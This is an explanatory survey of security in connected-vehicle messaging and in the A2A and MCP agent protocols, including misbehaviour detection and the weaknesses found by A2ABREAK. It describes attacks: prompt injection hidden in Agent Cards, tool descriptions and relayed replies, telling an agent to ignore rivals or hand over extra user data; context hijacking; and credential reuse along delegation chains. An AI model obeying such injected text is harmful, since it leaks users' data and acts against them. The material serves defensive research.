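Existing defences caught at most about 13% of these attacks. One compares all the data two cars share and looks for a large overall difference, but the attack changes only about 50 of 140,000 locations in that data. Another looks for areas where the combined picture contradicts what a car sees for itself, but a half-metre shift creates too small an area to trigger it. The researchers' own defence concentrates on the few objects that could affect the car's next move. It caught 58–84% of attacks in simulated data and 49–53% in data from real vehicles, at a threshold that also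 flagged 5% of clean cases.

A car can check a shared object against its own view only if it can see the object, and perception sharing is most valuable when it can't. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) tested two defences against attacks that make objects disappear. Both still let the attacker hide most objects that only the other car could see. One defence did somewhat better on two of the systems tested, but it also produced more false objects, about 5.5 per frame instead of 4.2.

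More cars can help if they have different views, but *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) found that an attacker can respond by placing false objects where several cars see poorly. A defence in which cars also exchange detailed maps of occupied and empty space resisted the attack better, but requires sending more data.

### How cars and authorities catch lies

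Misbehaviour detection starts in the receiving car. Its computer checks whether a message is plausible given the sender's earlier messages and the laws of motion. If the sender is in view, the receiver can also compare the message with data from its own camera or radar.

The receiver can ignore a suspicious message immediately and report it to the misbehaviour authority. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) sets a common format for these reports. An investigation can take far longer than the two seconds before the collision in Gaber and colleagues' simulation, so only the receiving car can prevent the first crash. Revocation can later stop the liar from sending more false messages.

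Plausibility checks fail if the lie is consistent. In an attack called SixPack, a car broadcasts that it is braking hard but drives on normally. It then reports a gradual, realistic recovery until its false position matches its true one again. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues simulated a newer version of this attack in *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (2026), using Luxembourg traffic with 27 attackers among 536 cars. When a tenth of the available cars took part in detection, a little over 40% of the flags from a standard detection system were correct. When all of them took part, this fell to about 23%, because the extra cars mostly added redundant reports and more false alarms.

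The researchers then compared each car's claimed position with the positions of cars detected by cameras on traffic lights. The system flagged any claimed position more than two metres from a detected car. With cameras at all 43 junctions that had traffic lights, every flag was correct, and the system caught roughly 89% of the false messages.

The method would be harder to use on real streets. Satellite positions can be wrong by up to five metres among tall buildings, so honest cars would sometimes fail a two-metre test. The method also needs a camera at every place it protects. One advantage, shared with the buried detectors that Chen and colleagues suggested, is that its evidence doesn't come from the sender.

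### Senders who adapt

Detectors that use machine learning do well on standard tests, but those tests mostly contain fixed lies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) describes a detector trained to judge a sequence of messages. Its accuracy was between 91% and 100% on five standard lies, such as a constant false position or a random speed, compared with between 78% and 99% for a simpler detector based on decision trees.

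The attacker then adapted. Some data always goes missing on the road, and the attacker filled these gaps with values that resemble normal traffic. This required knowing only the averages and spread of normal data, without access to the detector. This attack evaded the sequence detector in 58–78% of attempts, but the simpler detector in only 0.3–35%.

The sequence detector's overall accuracy stayed around 90% throughout, so someone who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the attack. The simpler detector isn't always safer, though. When the attacker instead suppressed data from complete messages, the simpler detector's score fell by about 16%, compared with at most 7% for the sequence detector.

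*VehiGAN* (Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) combined several models to make a misbehaviour detector harder to evade. The system outperformed the alternatives on 20 of 35 kinds of misbehaviour and did about as well on the rest. Under strong adaptive attacks, it improved false-positive rates by about 92%, which matters because an attacker may try to discredit a detector by making it flag honest messages.

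Shah (2026) argues in *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of Learning-Based V2X Misbehavior Detection Systems* that high scores against predefined attacks are little evidence that a detector will catch senders who change their messages to evade it. Sedar and Kalalas' results support this. A detection rate is useful only with a description of what the attacker knew and could change.

### Why most flags could be wrong

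Even a very accurate detector would have trouble if liars are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 million cars have the radio and 10,000 of them lie. A detector catches 95% of the liars and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest cars:

- Liars flagged: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500
- Honest cars flagged: 0.1% of 99,990,000 = 99,990

That makes about 109,500 flags, of which under 9% are right. In general, if a share *p* of cars lie, and the detector flags a share *d* of liars and a share *f* of honest cars, the share of correct flags is:

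*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. In the Luxembourg simulation, 5% of cars were attackers, and at that rate 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Experiments need many attackers to produce enough data, but this makes detectors look much more reliable than they would be on real roads. For 99% of flags to be correct in the hypothetical fleet, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest car in a million.

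The example also assumes that the detector checks each car only once. If it checked every car weekly and its errors were independent, about 5% of honest cars, or roughly five million, would be falsely flagged at least once within a year.

Revoking every flagged car automatically would therefore be a mistake. It would exclude nearly 100,000 honest cars to stop 9,500 lying ones, and other cars would then ignore the honest cars' true warnings. The revocation list would also be about 11 times longer than the 10,000 entries that the US designers assume every car can store, so some cars might not have room for the entries that identify lying cars. An attacker who could trigger false flags could also get other people's cars revoked.

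Matching the response to the strength of the evidence makes more sense. A car can reasonably ignore a message on weak evidence, because a mistake means missing only one warning. Revocation should require stronger evidence, such as a second, independent check. If that check had the same error rates, it would confirm the flags on 9,025 lying cars and only about 100 honest ones, so about 99% of the remaining flags would be right.

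It is difficult to make the second check independent. Tall buildings can distort the measured position of every car on a street, so ten reports from that street may all reflect the same error. One attacker with 20 pseudonyms could also file 20 reports against an honest neighbour, so the authority would need to confirm that the reports came from different cars. Camera or radar evidence is better than more reports of the same kind, but collecting and reviewing it takes time, and the liar's certificates remain valid in the meantime.

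### Has it happened on public roads?

None of these studies cites a case of a certified car using false V2X messages to attack traffic on a public road. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely. Few cars have V2X radios and fewer act on the messages automatically, so an attacker has had little to gain. An attack could also go unnoticed, because a false position from a certified car looks much like a fault in its satellite receiver. To tell an attack from a fault, investigators would need independent evidence of where the car was, and probably access to its software.

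## How do AI agents find each other and delegate work?

An AI agent that needs help has to find a suitable agent, log in and explain the job, whereas a car broadcasts to everyone in range. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol sets the rules for these steps. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. By November the current version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was close to release, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026).

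Suppose Nora, who lives in Dublin, asks her AI agent to book a trip to Lisbon from 9 to 12 March for at most €600. Her agent gives the job to a travel agent, an AI system that another company runs. The travel agent then asks a payment company's agent to take the money. In A2A's terms, Nora's agent is the client and the travel agent is the remote agent. The travel agent becomes a client too when it contacts the payment agent.

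Each of these exchanges can go through six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination. Simple jobs skip the interruption.

### Discovery through the Agent Card

An A2A agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements are in a file called the Agent Card. By default, the file is at the path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the company's web domain, so a client that knows the domain also knows where to look. A simplified card for the travel agent might look like this:

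```json
{
  "name": "Example Travel booking agent",
  "description": "Books flights and hotels in Europe.",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Travel Ltd" },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "travel.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "securitySchemes": { "login": "OAuth 2.0" },
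  "securityRequirements": { "login": ["make-bookings"] },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "book-trip",
      "description": "Book a return flight and hotel within a budget.",
      "examples": ["Dublin to Lisbon, 9-12 March, under 600 euros"] }
  ]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` field specifies where the client should connect and which version and message format to use. A real card often lists several options in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it supports. The agent is bound by what it declares in the `capabilities` field. This card doesn't declare support for push notifications, so the travel agent must return an error if a client tries to set them up.

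A client that uses a language model will probably choose between agents by reading their `skills`. *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare) compares the example requests in these entries to product copy. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how software at the cloud data company Eon turns each new card into a tool description for the company's assistant. The assistant then relies on each agent's description of itself to decide when to use it, which gives the agent's owner a reason to exaggerate.

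The fixed path helps only if Nora's agent already knows the travel company's domain. Otherwise the agent has to find the company through a registry, or a developer has to enter the address by hand. A2A doesn't define a standard way to query a registry, so it is more useful for learning about a known agent than for finding a new one.

### Logging in and sending the request

A2A uses the web's existing login methods. The card lists which ones the remote agent accepts, such as OAuth, a secret API key, or certificates on both sides. Here, Nora's agent obtains an OAuth token that allows it to make bookings, and attaches the token to its requests.

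The client may also want to check the Agent Card itself. Version 1.0 of A2A introduced signed cards, which the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents as a way to verify an agent's identity. The signature doesn't show that the card's claims are true.

A token may also identify the client without identifying the person it acts for. Schifter found no standard place in A2A for the user's identity. Eon needed it because teams and regions can define an "active customer" differently, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Eon's developers put the user's identity inside the conversation identifier, which works because Eon runs the agents at both ends. Two unrelated companies would first have to agree on such a workaround.

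To start the job, Nora's agent calls an operation named `SendMessage`. A message has one or more parts, each containing text, a file or structured data. Hers could contain the sentence "Book a return flight and hotel in Lisbon, 9–12 March, for at most €600". The travel agent could answer a quick question directly, but for a booking it creates a task, which is a piece of work with its own identifier. Nora's agent can use the identifier to follow progress.

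### Carrying out the task

The task begins as "submitted" and moves to "working" when the travel agent starts on it. Nora's agent can keep one connection open until the result arrives, ask for the latest state from time to time, or receive a stream of updates. If the card lists push notifications, Nora's agent can instead give the travel agent an address to contact when something changes.

A poor choice of connection method can make a working agent look broken. Eon's assistant at first held a silent connection open for each job. One of its agents sat behind a gateway that timed out after 60 seconds, so every longer job failed, and so did every retry. The same jobs worked when engineers ran them locally. Streaming fixed the problem because regular updates kept the connection active.

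### Stopping for an answer or a permission

The cheapest trip the travel agent can find costs €640, so the agent changes the task's state to "input required" and asks whether it may exceed the budget. Nora's agent can ask her, or answer on its own if its developer allows it. A2A lets the task pause for an answer, but doesn't guarantee that a person makes the decision.

Nora accepts, and the travel agent asks the payment agent to collect €640. The payment agent won't do this without proof of her approval, so it sets its task to "authorisation required". Because the travel agent can't approve the payment on her behalf, it pauses the booking too, and the request for approval goes back along the delegation chain to Nora.

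| Event | Booking task | Payment task |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's agent sends the request | Submitted | None yet |
| The travel agent searches | Working | None yet |
| The trip costs more than €600 | Input required | None yet |
| Nora accepts €640 | Working | Submitted |
| The payment agent needs her approval | Authorisation required | Authorisation required |
| Nora approves the payment | Working | Working |
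| The payment goes through | Working | Completed |
| The travel agent issues the tickets | Completed | Completed |

A2A has no single record that covers both the booking and the payment. They are separate tasks with separate identifiers, and each company keeps its own history. If the payment goes through but the booking then fails, A2A won't automatically refund the money, so the companies have to handle the refund in their own software.

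Nora's approval also needs limits. Version 1.0 deliberately doesn't define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents. Nora might think she has approved a single €640 payment while the payment company's software keeps the permission for later bookings.

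### Ending the task

A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and after that it accepts no more messages. The travel agent returns the tickets and hotel confirmation as "artifacts", A2A's name for the output of a task. If Nora decides the next day that she wants a later flight, her agent has to open a new task, which it can link to the old one with a shared context identifier.

Error reports have to reach the client's language model as well as its software. At Eon, some errors arrived without any text, and the software dropped them before they reached the model. With no sign of a failure, the model answered from the information it already had. If Nora's agent had the same flaw, it might tell her that the trip is booked even though the travel agent had reported a failure.

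Eon's developers now turn every error into text. Their first attempt went too far, and the assistant kept citing one old error in later answers instead of trying the agent again.

### Opaque execution

Nora's agent sees the Agent Card, the state of its task and whatever the travel agent sends, but not the travel agent's model, instructions, memory or tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution". Agents cooperate using what they declare and exchange, without having to share their plans or how their tools work.

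Opacity makes it easier for companies to work together. The travel company can keep its contracts with hotels secret, and it can replace its model without asking clients to change anything. Eon also wants customers to be able to connect agents whose code it will never see.

The disadvantage is that the client can't check the work. The travel agent may have compared 40 hotels or picked the one that pays it the highest commission, and its message could be the same either way. Nora's agent may not learn that a third company handled the payment. In a longer chain, each client deals only with the agent it called, so it's possible that nobody sees the whole job.

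Schifter describes the lack of provenance, a record of where an answer came from, as the biggest gap Eon encountered. For example, an agent might report that "tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". The reader couldn't tell which tables the number came from, how up to date they were or what counted as success, yet the assistant would repeat it as fact.

Eon therefore wrote an A2A extension that attaches the database query, the age of each source and any caveats to the answer. This helps people catch honest mistakes. A dishonest agent could presumably invent this record too, so a client that doesn't trust the sender would still need independent evidence.

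### How an agent uses tools through MCP

The travel agent needs airline data to search for flights, and it can get this data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains or manages the AI model, in this case the travel agent's program. A server is a program that offers data or functions, such as an airline's flight search. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with that server. An MCP client is therefore a component inside one application, unlike an A2A client, which can be a whole agent.

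A server can offer three things:

- **Tools** are functions that the model can call, such as `search_flights` or `reserve_room`.
- **Resources** are data that the application can read, such as an airline's baggage rules.
- **Prompts** are ready-made instructions that a user can select, such as a template for planning a business trip.

The travel agent's client requests a list of tools from the flight server, and the host passes their descriptions to the model. The model generates a call to `search_flights` with Dublin, Lisbon and 9 March as inputs. The host checks that the call is allowed, the client sends it, and the server returns a list of flights for the model to read.

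The host also has to keep servers apart. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification, states that a server should receive only the information it needs and shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. For example, the hotel server doesn't need to know which flight Nora chose. This separation depends on the host because it decides what to send to each server.

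### What changed in MCP in July 2026

The specification of 28 July 2026 made the core of MCP stateless, so a server can process each request without information from earlier ones. Previously, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on a version and a set of features. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request.

Sessions caused trouble for large services. Suppose an airline runs ten copies of its flight server and splits requests among them. If copy 3 opened the session and the next request went to copy 7, copy 7 might have no record of the session's identifier, and the request would fail, as Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains. To prevent this, the airline would have to send each client back to the same copy or synchronise session records across all ten.

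Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to keep information between requests, such as a half-finished booking, can issue an explicit handle like "basket-71". The model passes the handle back as an ordinary argument in its next call. The protocol's developers argue this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. But a model that can see a handle could also reveal it to someone else, so the server should check who is using it.

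The new version also changes how clients recover from a lost connection. Previously, a client could resume a broken stream of responses. Now the request is lost and the client must send it again with a new identifier, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Repeating a flight search is harmless, but if `reserve_room` succeeded just before the connection broke, the second request could reserve a second room unless the server recognises the duplicate.

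Another change makes it easier for a server to ask the user for confirmation. The server can respond to a call with "input required" and a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Earlier versions needed a connection that stayed open while the user decided. The database company Supabase, whose MCP server keeps no sessions, plans to use the new method to ask users to confirm a project's cost or a query that would delete data.

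The release also tightened the login rules. A client must now use its credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them. If the authorisation server's response includes its identity, the client must check that identity before exchanging a login code for a token. This closes a loophole that let a client confuse one authorisation server with another.

Requests over the web now include the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. A company could therefore block `delete_booking` at its network gateway without reading every message in full.

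Many of these changes are incompatible with older software, so old and new versions will run side by side for some time. The developers have promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a deprecated feature.

### Using A2A and MCP together

Schifter distinguishes A2A from MCP by who decides what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data, and the caller interprets them. An A2A agent interprets the question and decides which data to use. A request such as "find flights from Dublin to Lisbon on 9 March" suits an MCP tool. "Find Nora a sensible trip" suits an A2A agent because it requires judgement.

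MCP and A2A overlap. A developer can put an agent behind an MCP tool, and MCP's optional Tasks extension supports long-running jobs, which are also one of the main reasons to use A2A. A company that controls both agents may not need A2A. Eon runs about 20 specialist agents inside one service with ordinary function calls. It adopted A2A only for three that had to run separately, including agents that customers supply.

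### Other protocols

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) focuses on how agents with no prior relationship can verify each other's identity. Under A2A, Nora's agent may need to register with the travel company before it can log in. ANP gives each agent a decentralised identifier, an address that leads to a document containing the agent's public key. The agent signs its request, and the receiver fetches the document and uses the key to check the signature, so the two don't need accounts with the same provider. ANP also has a layer for negotiating which format to use.

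Researchers at the University of Oxford proposed Agora in 2024 to let agents develop their own message formats. Two agents begin in ordinary language. If they often exchange the same kind of request, they agree on a written "protocol document" and have their models write code that handles those requests without a language model. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cost about a fifth as much as using natural language throughout. Each document has an identifier calculated from its contents, so two agents can confirm that they are following the same rules. An outside auditor would need a copy of the document to interpret their messages.

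Payment protocols address how a seller can know that the buyer authorised an agent to spend money, which A2A leaves open. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user approved. A mandate can cover one exact purchase or set limits for a later one. The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 60 payment and financial organisations supported AP2. The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe instead gives the seller a payment token with limits such as a maximum amount. A mandate for "a trip to Lisbon under €700" would help settle a dispute over whether Nora agreed to pay, but it wouldn't stop her agent from choosing a bad hotel within that budget.

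The x402 protocol is meant for small automatic payments. A server answers a request with the price, and the client pays in digital currency and sends the request again. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an online catalogue, lists one agent that sells services this way from $0.001 per call. At that price nobody would want to approve each payment, so a cap on total spending would be a sensible safeguard.

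### How many agents use A2A?

More than 150 organisations support A2A, which is the usual evidence of its success, but the total seems to have changed little in the year to August 2026. The Linux Foundation announced the figure in April 2026 and compared it with about 50 a year earlier. However, Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* dates that rise to July 2025, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still gave "over 150" in August 2026. The total also includes organisations with very different levels of commitment, because a company can endorse a protocol without running any agents that use it.

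Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all built A2A into their cloud platforms, and the project reports production use in supply chains and financial services. Neither shows how much work agents delegate through it. In *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, Dougherty (2026), a developer who recommends the protocol, wrote in September that it "continues to have low usage" and that most advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine. This is one developer's impression, and Dougherty gives no data to support it.

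API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) describes an August 2026 search of its catalogue of 22,341 API providers (organisations that let other software use their services). The search found Agent Cards for 65 providers, or 0.3%, and only ten of the 65 had one that a client following the specification could read. Some of the other cards had the wrong structure, and some weren't at the standard path. According to the report, a company can publish a faulty card without getting an error message.

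The 0.3% is a poor estimate of how many agents use A2A. The search looked for public cards, so it would miss agents that are on private networks or share their cards through a private registry. Eon's agents could easily be among them. Many providers in the catalogue may also have no reason to run an agent. The report's details also warrant caution because AI generated it from public data.

Later counts from the same group are higher. Its undated online catalogue lists 421 providers with cards and marks 258 of them as conforming. Lane (2026), in *Splunk Put An A2A Card On Its Agent Observability Docs*, appears to count 934 conforming cards by November. Some of this growth could come from a larger catalogue or a wider search rather than more use.

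The catalogue's grades are also doubtful. It marks cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, but according to Ghumare, version 1.0 introduced that field. Some of the cards marked down may therefore be following the current rules. Others are clearly out of date, such as the 36 at a path that A2A abandoned in July 2025, where a current client wouldn't look.

Part of the confusion comes from how fast the protocol changed. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* notes that the official JavaScript library didn't fully support version 1.0 until four months after the specification was final. Eon was still using version 0.3 in August 2026.

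Judging by downloads, MCP is much more widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that MCP's software libraries were downloaded more than 400 million times a month in July 2026, four times the rate at the start of the year. On the same day, the protocol's developers reported close to half a billion downloads for the main libraries. Both figures include repeat downloads.

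Some companies have also chosen MCP where they could have used A2A. Lane reports that Splunk, which sells monitoring software, published an Agent Card for its documentation, while its competitors Datadog and New Relic chose MCP instead. For now, a flaw in widely used MCP software probably exposes many more systems than a similar flaw in A2A.

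## What can a rule-abiding AI agent do to the others?

An AI agent can follow every rule of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol and still read another customer's conversation, collect credentials meant for someone else, or win work by claiming skills it doesn't have. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identifies eleven such weaknesses in version 1.0 of the specification. None depends on a coding error, so software that implements the protocol correctly could still have all eleven.

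### Searching a specification for gaps

The attacker in this analysis logs in properly, sends only valid messages and can't break encryption. All participants, including the attacker, obey every MUST and SHOULD in A2A's rules and turn on every optional safeguard, such as signing their Agent Cards. A2A leaves many protections optional, and attacks on systems that skip them would be easy to find. If an attack still works with every protection turned on, there must be a gap in the rules themselves.

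The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to turn the specification's prose into 929 statements. One pass collected definitions, such as the states a task can be in, and another collected rules with words like MUST. The models then compared each statement with the original text, and people checked the results between stages. Only 283 of the statements described a change from one state to another. Removing duplicates left a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, which covers an A2A interaction from reading the Agent Card to the end of the task.

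A model then searched the map for dangerous paths, such as one that reaches private data without a permission check. A path counted as a weakness only if it broke one of the specification's own security goals and no rule of any strength prevented it.

Five runs produced 17 candidate weaknesses. An automatic check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They judged 11 to be real and one to be a duplicate, and found that existing rules already prevented the remaining four. The tool's precision was therefore 11 out of the 15 distinct candidates that passed the check, or 73.3%. This figure measures the tool's findings before human review, and the researchers removed the false alarms before publishing the weaknesses.

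Precision also doesn't measure how many weaknesses the search missed. The paper reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that the tool found. At 73.3% precision, that score implies a recall of 100%. Recall could be that high only because the reviewers looked for real weaknesses among the tool's own candidates, and nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws to compare them with.

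The map made a difference. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without it, the model proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same checks, mostly because the model had overlooked a rule that prevented them. A complete run costs only about $41, and a person needs at most about 15 minutes to review each finding, whereas earlier work on mobile phone standards took about 2,800 hours of expert annotation. Both the maintainers and an attacker could therefore afford to repeat the search for every new version.

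| Stage | What the rules leave open | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills an agent advertises | Stolen data, false results |
| Discovery | The rules don't settle which signing keys a client should trust | Stolen data |
| Initiation | Conversation contexts have no owner | Leaked or corrupted conversations |
| Execution | A stream of updates can continue after the client loses access | Leaked data |
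| Execution | Results sent in pieces lack an integrity check | Altered results |
| Execution | Conditions can change between a permission check and the action | Unauthorised access |
| Execution | Nobody verifies the address that receives push notifications | Leaked data, overload |
| Interruption | A permission can stretch beyond its original purpose | Unauthorised access |
| Interruption | The user's identity disappears along a delegation chain | Stolen credentials |
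| Interruption | Agents can end up waiting for each other in a circle | Stalled tasks |
| Interruption | A paused task has no time limit | Stalled tasks |

The researchers traced these paths through a map of the rules and leave reproducing them in running software to later work. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) had already described six attacks on systems that use A2A. Some exploit the protocol's logic, and others exploit the supply chain.

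### Conversations without an owner

A2A groups related tasks under a shared context identifier, so an agent can refer back to a client's earlier messages. For Nora's trip to Lisbon, the travel agent's context might contain her budget, her travel dates and the payments she has approved.

The specification requires a permission check for every operation on a task, but not for the context it belongs to. Another customer of the travel company who knows Nora's context identifier can start a new task in her context. The travel agent may then use Nora's history to answer that customer. The customer's messages also become part of her history and could distort the answers she gets later.

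The attacker does have to know the context identifier. A long random one would be hard to guess, but developers don't necessarily treat it as a secret. For instance, the Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide recommends labelling monitoring records with context identifiers, which makes the identifiers visible to anyone who can read those records.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record the creator of each context as its owner and refuse access to everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it. Tasks already have owners in this sense.

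A developer with the username amit-raut had reported the same problem months earlier, in March 2026, after confirming it in version 0.3.25 of A2A's official Python library. The developer's proposed code change, *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, would have let developers turn on an ownership check. A maintainer replied that the protocol doesn't require a context to belong to a single user, and that the agent's developer decides who may use it. Another pointed out that the library doesn't store anything by context and only passes the identifier to the developer's own code, along with information about the logged-in user.

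### Who is asking, two agents later

In a delegation chain, each agent can identify only the agent that called it. Nora's agent logs in to the travel agent, which then logs in to the payment agent with its own credentials, so Nora's identity is lost at the first handover.

This causes trouble when the payment agent needs Nora's approval. Its request passes back through the travel agent to Nora's agent, without any standard field for who made it or on whose behalf. Nora sees a request that appears to come from her own agent. She can't use the protocol to check whether a payment company made the request or the travel agent invented it. The company that issues the credential can't tell either.

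If the credential then travels down the chain, a dishonest travel agent can keep a copy and use it again. A2A's guidance is to send credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent along the chain can read what passes through it. But the protocol doesn't identify that agent to Nora, so she may not know where to send the credential.

The proposed fix would require every request for approval to carry a signed token that names the original user and each agent in the chain. Any credential issued in response would work only for a stated recipient and only with that recipient's private key, so the travel agent couldn't use a copy.

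The web already has a method for issuing such tokens, called token exchange. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) compares it with simpler arrangements. If an agent uses its own token, the next system can't apply the user's permissions, so the agent might export 50,000 customer records because its service account is allowed to. If the agent forwards the user's token unchanged, the token reaches a system it was never issued for, which the MCP specification advises against. An exchanged token can name both the user and the agent, so the next system can apply a rule such as "finance staff may read these records through this agent, but not change them".

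A draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, applies a similar idea to A2A. Its "transaction tokens" are signed and short-lived, preserve the original user and context, and can't grant more access than the token they came from. AGNTCY describes them as suited to a single trust domain, but A2A is meant to connect separate companies. AGNTCY has sketched a token that names the user, both agents, the task and the one action allowed, but doesn't issue it yet.

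If such a token named Nora, it would also reveal her identity to every company in the chain, even one that only needs to know that some approved customer agreed to pay. Pseudonyms could presumably help, as they do for cars, although someone would still need to be able to trace a disputed payment.

Schifter describes Eon's workaround, which puts the user's identity in the context identifier. This would be risky between strangers, because the client can supply that identifier and could write someone else's name in it.

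### Skills that nobody has checked

An Agent Card lists an agent's skills in the agent's own words. An agent could claim to handle visa applications, receive scans of Nora's passport, and return a convincing but invented confirmation. This would break no A2A rule and trigger no protocol error. If Nora's agent passed the confirmation to a hotel's agent, that agent would be working from false information too.

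Signing the card doesn't help, because the signature shows only who published it. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement about a particular skill. The statement would also name the agent, its key and how long the statement is valid. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would have to check the statement against its own list of trusted signers. The client couldn't rely on a key address in the card, since a dishonest agent could point to a key it controls.

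*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes a similar system of signed credentials that state what an agent can do. Clients would check a shared registry to see whether a credential has been withdrawn, and an agent would receive permissions only for the duration of a task. The credentials resemble vehicle certificates, which list the messages their holders may send.

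It's harder to certify a skill than a type of message. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A gives skills no defined meaning, only names, tags and examples. A third party that certifies "books trips in Europe" would first have to decide what counts as a competent booking and how to test it. A travel company could also replace its agent's model the day after the test without telling anyone. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't cover how the agent behaves while it works. The proposal's main benefit may be that someone other than the agent's owner is accountable for the claim.

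### Testing the fixes and changing the rules

The researchers checked these three fixes with software that searches a simplified model of the protocol for a sequence of steps that breaks a security goal. The software found such a sequence for each weakness when the model had only A2A's existing protections, but found none once the proposed fix was added. This is good evidence that the fixes address the right gap, but the check covered only the model, and real software could still implement them badly. The fixes for the other eight weaknesses haven't been checked this way, and the researchers haven't yet assessed whether any of the fixes would break existing A2A software.

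Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity weaknesses, which they consider the most severe, to the A2A project. Its Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification. According to DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol*, the committee includes representatives from Google, Microsoft, AWS and five other companies.

The working draft that AGNTCY described in August 2026 is already stricter about permissions. Under it, an agent must not treat the "authorisation required" state as permission to do anything. It also must not assume that a credential it received during one interruption covers later messages in the same task, unless the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension says so. If Nora approves one €640 payment, the travel agent can't assume by default that she has also approved an upgrade.

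The new wording should make permissions less likely to be applied too broadly. But it doesn't pass Nora's identity along the chain, and it still leaves the meaning of a permission to be defined outside the core protocol. That definition could go in the A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), which began as an experiment in May and may still change.

### Instructions hidden in descriptions and replies

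A message can redirect an AI agent to a different task, because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and other agents' messages as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey and which it should only read. The speed field in a car's safety message can contain a false number, but it can't give the receiving car a different task.

An agent can endanger a client before any task begins. The client's model chooses an agent by reading the descriptions and example requests in several Agent Cards. A description could include an instruction to ignore the other candidates, or to send more of the user's data than the job requires. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input. A signature lets the client detect whether someone has altered a card, for example by copying a trusted one and changing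 only the address, but it doesn't protect against instructions that the card's own publisher wrote.

MCP has the same problem with tool descriptions, which a model also reads to decide which tools to use. Replies are just as risky. An honest AI travel agent might pass on a hotel review that contains an instruction, without its own model detecting it. The instruction could even be for each agent that reads it to pass it on.

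Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do, but an agent that can't spend money may still be able to ask a more powerful agent to spend it. Budzyn and colleagues warn that a customer-facing agent could misread even a harmless request and delegate an unsafe action to an agent with more privileges. The second agent would receive a properly authenticated request from another agent in the same system.

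Free text also makes A2A requests difficult to filter. A network gateway can block an MCP request by its tool name, but an A2A request has no field for the requested skill, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the message. A gateway would need to interpret the message to decide whether to block it, and a program that can do that might be open to the same manipulation.

AGNTCY proposes that the client declare the intended operation in a separate field. If Nora's agent declares "search for trips" but the message asks for a cancellation, the travel agent can refuse. The declaration could only narrow what the client is already allowed to do, because otherwise a client could declare permissions it doesn't have. Comparing the declaration with the message should catch instructions that slip in unnoticed. It would help less if the client's own model had been fooled into declaring the harmful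 operation, so the receiving agent would still need its own limits.

Eon uses a simpler safeguard. For each outside agent, an administrator can decide whether the assistant may choose it unprompted or only when a user asks for it by name. Under the second setting, an agent can't use its description to get the assistant to select it.

### How four protocols compare

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares A2A with MCP, Agora and ANP on twelve weaknesses across setup, operation and updates. For each protocol, it rates the likelihood and impact of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. A product of 6 or 9 counts as high risk, and 3 or 4 as medium.

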